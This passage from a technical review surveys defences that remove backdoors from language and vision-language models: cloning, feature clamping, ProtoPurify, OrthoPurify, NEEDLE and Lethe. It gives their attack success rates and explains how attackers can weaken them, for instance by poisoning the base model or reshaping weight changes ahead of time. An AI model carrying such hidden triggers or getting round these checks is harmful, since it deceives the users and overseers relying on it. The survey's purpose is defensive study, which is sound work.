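The text used to train the clone needs to cover the abilities the clone should keep. A neuron in a model with 8 billion weights typically has a few thousand incoming weights, and each token gives one equation for them, so a few pages of text supply as many equations as unknowns. But the neuron's inputs vary only as the subject matter of those pages does. If the pages contain no Korean or computer code, the clone is unlikely to learn either, just as it is unlikely to learn the trigger. MEDIC's importance weights would make this worse, because a neuron that matters only for Korean may score low on English text.

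A defender can cover the whole CIFAR-10 task by collecting 250 images of each class, but a general language model has no comparable list of abilities to cover. Collecting more text helps, but nobody can check trillions of tokens for triggers. De Muri and colleagues found that even single words from a trigger can pass a backdoor to a student model.

A defender could reduce both problems by starting the clone from a clean base model, the general model as it was before the attacker fine-tuned it. The clone would then have to learn only what fine-tuning added. No one seems to have published a test of neuron-matched cloning on a large language model from either starting point. The most similar working methods edit the suspect model instead of cloning it.

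### Resetting features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for separating a backdoor from real abilities. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $r$ as a much longer list of features $z$, only a few of them active at a time:

$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(r), \qquad r \approx \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used these features to study backdoors in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared a clean and a poisoned version of each model on inputs with and without the trigger. The table shows the average activation of four features in their tests.

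| Role of the feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature resembles a trigger-specific pathway, and a mixed feature resembles a shared one. When the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples, 47% of the features that contributed most to the backdoor were interaction features. In clean-label attacks, only 21% were, and 46% were mixed. Features that fit none of the other rules are also classified as mixed, so the mixed share may overstate how much the two tasks overlap. Still, the pattern fits the finding that pruning has difficulty removing clean-label backdoors from image models.

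To remove a backdoor, Zeng and colleagues look for features whose average activation on the inputs they want to protect, $\mu_i^{\text{sus}}$, differs from the average on a small clean set, $\mu_i^{\text{clean}}$:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{sus}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's standard deviation on the clean set, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. MEDIC's activation score is also in standard deviations, but MEDIC copies the neurons that deviate most on clean images. This method instead replaces the values of the features that deviate most, each time the model runs, with those from a reference model given the same input, without changing the weights.

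The tests covered topic classification, film reviews and harmful requests, with a rare word, a phrase or a sentence style as the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 15.4% when the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and at most 28.2% when it was the public base model. Accuracy fell by a few points at most.

These figures are optimistic because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they reached with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not find that setting. The score also depends on how many of the protected inputs carry the trigger. If one in 100 did, the average activation of the interaction feature in the table would rise by only about 0.14. A defender who has a clean model for the same task could also use that model instead. Zeng and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to check that the features they found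 cause the backdoor behaviour, and it is more convincing for that purpose than as a repair.

### Weakening weight changes that resemble known backdoors

ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, works on the suspect model's weight change, meaning the difference between its weights and those of the base model. It assumes that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, so a defender can learn what to look for by planting some:

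1. Fine-tune the base model twice on the same public dataset, once with poisoned examples and once without, and subtract the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's.
2. Repeat this for several attacks and datasets, and average the differences for each dataset to get a set of "prototypes".
3. Pick the prototype most similar to the suspect model's weight change, and find the layer at which the similarity rises sharply.
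4. From that layer upwards, split each matrix of weight changes into simple components and shrink those that match the prototype.

The last step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of independent input–output patterns:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad c_i = \left|\langle \Delta P,\ a_i b_i^\top \rangle\right|$$

$\lambda_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$, $\Delta P$ is the matching part of the prototype, and $c_i$ measures how well pattern $i$ agrees with $\Delta P$. ProtoPurify cuts $\lambda_i$ by 90 to 100% wherever $c_i$ is unusually large for that matrix.

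Subtracting the clean model in step 1 is essential, because otherwise the prototype also contains the changes that teach the model its real task. Without the subtraction, ASRs on film reviews were 46 to 74%, compared with 4 to 16% for the full method. On a dataset of emotions, omitting it reduced accuracy to between 0 and 24%.

The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with five classification datasets and four attacks. The attacks included one that edits the weights directly, one that needs several trigger words at once, and one that responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. The paper's summary gives an attack success rate below 10%, but 24 of the 40 classification results are higher, with a maximum of 33.1%. Results on conversations were more consistent, at 6 to 9%, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks. Applying the defense to clean models lowered their accuracy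 by 1.6 and 2.6 points in two tests.

The defender has to build a pool of prototypes for each architecture, but can then repair a model in 5 to 10 minutes without further training. An attacker who knows the method can strengthen the backdoor's components in advance. Strengthening them by 20% left average attack success rates of 8.6% and 11.1% on two datasets, and strengthening them by 50% reduced the model's own accuracy to 48.3%.

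Other research gives mixed support to the idea that different backdoors rely on the same mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and training it away, in the hope of suppressing an unknown one too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found in six language models that unlearning one backdoor can weaken several others. But when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried planting and removing a backdoor in a model that retrieves documents for a search system, the original backdoor remained. Pruning 30% of that model's weights and fine-tuning the rest did not help either. On one set of questions, the search system scored 54.2 without the trigger and 25.5 with it, almost the same as before the repair.

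### Removing unusual directions

OrthoPurify needs no examples of other backdoors. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applies it to models that answer questions about images. In these models, an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into input for a language model, and the attacker usually poisons the adapter.

The defender fine-tunes the original, public adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is too little training to produce a good model, but it shows which directions ordinary fine-tuning takes. OrthoPurify then finds the ten strongest directions in the suspect adapter's weight change and compares them with the ten strongest in the clean one. Most lie within 30 degrees of a clean direction, while the backdoor's lie more than 70 degrees away. OrthoPurify removes every direction beyond 50 degrees:

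$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions to remove. Everything else in the weight change stays as it was.

OrthoPurify cut the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests, which combined two models, two tasks and six attacks. Most models did their ordinary task about as well as before or better, though one lost nearly nine points on visual questions. Fine-Pruning was inconsistent on the same models. For one captioning model, it left an ASR of 0.59% with a BadNets trigger and 86.91% with a faint pattern blended into the image. OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion weights. Against a backdoor in the image encoder, it left an ASR of 6.84%, close to a clean model's 2.73%.

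Another experiment kept only the suspicious directions in the weight change. The attack success rate was low, so the backdoor also relied on directions that serve the real task. A repair can therefore disable the backdoor by removing only part of what it uses, provided the backdoor cannot work without that part.

The clear gap between 30 and 70 degrees may disappear if the attacker expects this defence. When the attacker penalised weight changes outside the clean directions, the angles shrank, and the defender had to lower the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees to bring the ASR to 0%. The paper advises using the lowest threshold that preserves ordinary performance, which a defender can find without the trigger.

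A defender who knows the trigger can find the backdoor's direction without a base model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) subtracts a language model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on triggered ones, then edits the weights so that they no longer write to the resulting direction. In one test on a Gemma model, this simple edit lowered the ASR to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The full method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions, which limited the increase to 5.8 points. Its average ASR over six attacks was 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. The ASR was highest on backdoors that make the model refuse, where it reached 15.5%.

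### Diluting the whole model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, do not select any part of the model. They fine-tune the clean base model on about 10% of the task's training data, using a cheap method that trains small added matrices, and merge the result with the suspect model. The merge follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but for models this similar it is close to a weighted average:

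$$\theta_{\text{merged}} \approx \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-t)\,\Delta_{\text{suspect}} + t\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

With $t = 0.5$, every change the attacker made shrinks by about half. The clean model's changes compensate for this on the real task but not on the backdoor. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Merging lowers the ASR much more than definitions do. For a Llama 2 model that classifies emotions, an attack with several trigger words had an ASR of 100%. Definitions alone lowered it to 98.2%, merging alone to 12.9%, and both together to 3.1%. Across eight attacks and five models, Lethe left ASRs below 7% on classification. An attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation was the hardest to remove, and still succeeded 16% of the time on a DeepSeek model. An attacker who subtracted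 a clean model from the poisoned one in advance raised the ASR after repair to as much as 15.3%.

Lethe did much worse in *Plato's Form*, a paper by several of the same researchers. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the ASR after Lethe exceeded 50% in 10 of 40 classification tests, with a maximum of 85.8%. The cause is unclear because the models and some of the datasets were different, but uniform dilution evidently does not weaken every backdoor enough.

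### What editing leaves in place

The table lists what each method needs and the highest ASR (%) in its main tests. The attacks differ too much for the last column to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | What the defender needs | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature clamping | Selected features, while the model runs | Sparse autoencoder, clean examples, base or clean fine-tuned model | 28.2 with base model, 15.4 with clean model |
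| ProtoPurify | Components of the weight change | Base model and simulated backdoors | 33.1 |
| OrthoPurify | Directions in the weight change | Base model and 64 clean examples | 0 |
| NEEDLE | One activation direction in each edited layer | The trigger, ordinary and harmful prompts | 15.5 |
| Lethe | The whole weight change | Base model and 10% of the task's data | 16.0 |

ProtoPurify, OrthoPurify and Lethe all rely on a clean base model. If an attacker poisoned the base model's training data, the base model and the suspect model could both contain the backdoor. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would then hide it, and Lethe would merge two backdoored models. A clone trained from random weights would not need a clean base model, although it could still learn the backdoor from its teacher.

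All five methods also keep most of the suspect model's weights. Lee and colleagues show why this can matter even when a repaired model behaves perfectly. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched their teacher closely. But when trained further on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did.

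Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, so a backdoor learned from a few examples may leave weaker traces than Korean did. The attack success rates in the table come from tests run right after repair, so they would not show whether further training quickly restores a backdoor. OrthoPurify removed most of the weight change along the suspicious directions, but up to 17% of its squared size remained.

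Lee and colleagues' results suggest using an edited model as the teacher for a randomly initialized student. When they suppressed an ability in a model and then distilled that model into a student, the student relearned the ability much more slowly than the edited model did. The student worked less well when the edit had damaged useful abilities or left much of the unwanted one intact. For a backdoored language model, editing before distilling would give the student a cleaner teacher than MEDIC has, but the defender would still have to train the student from scratch and find enough clean text.
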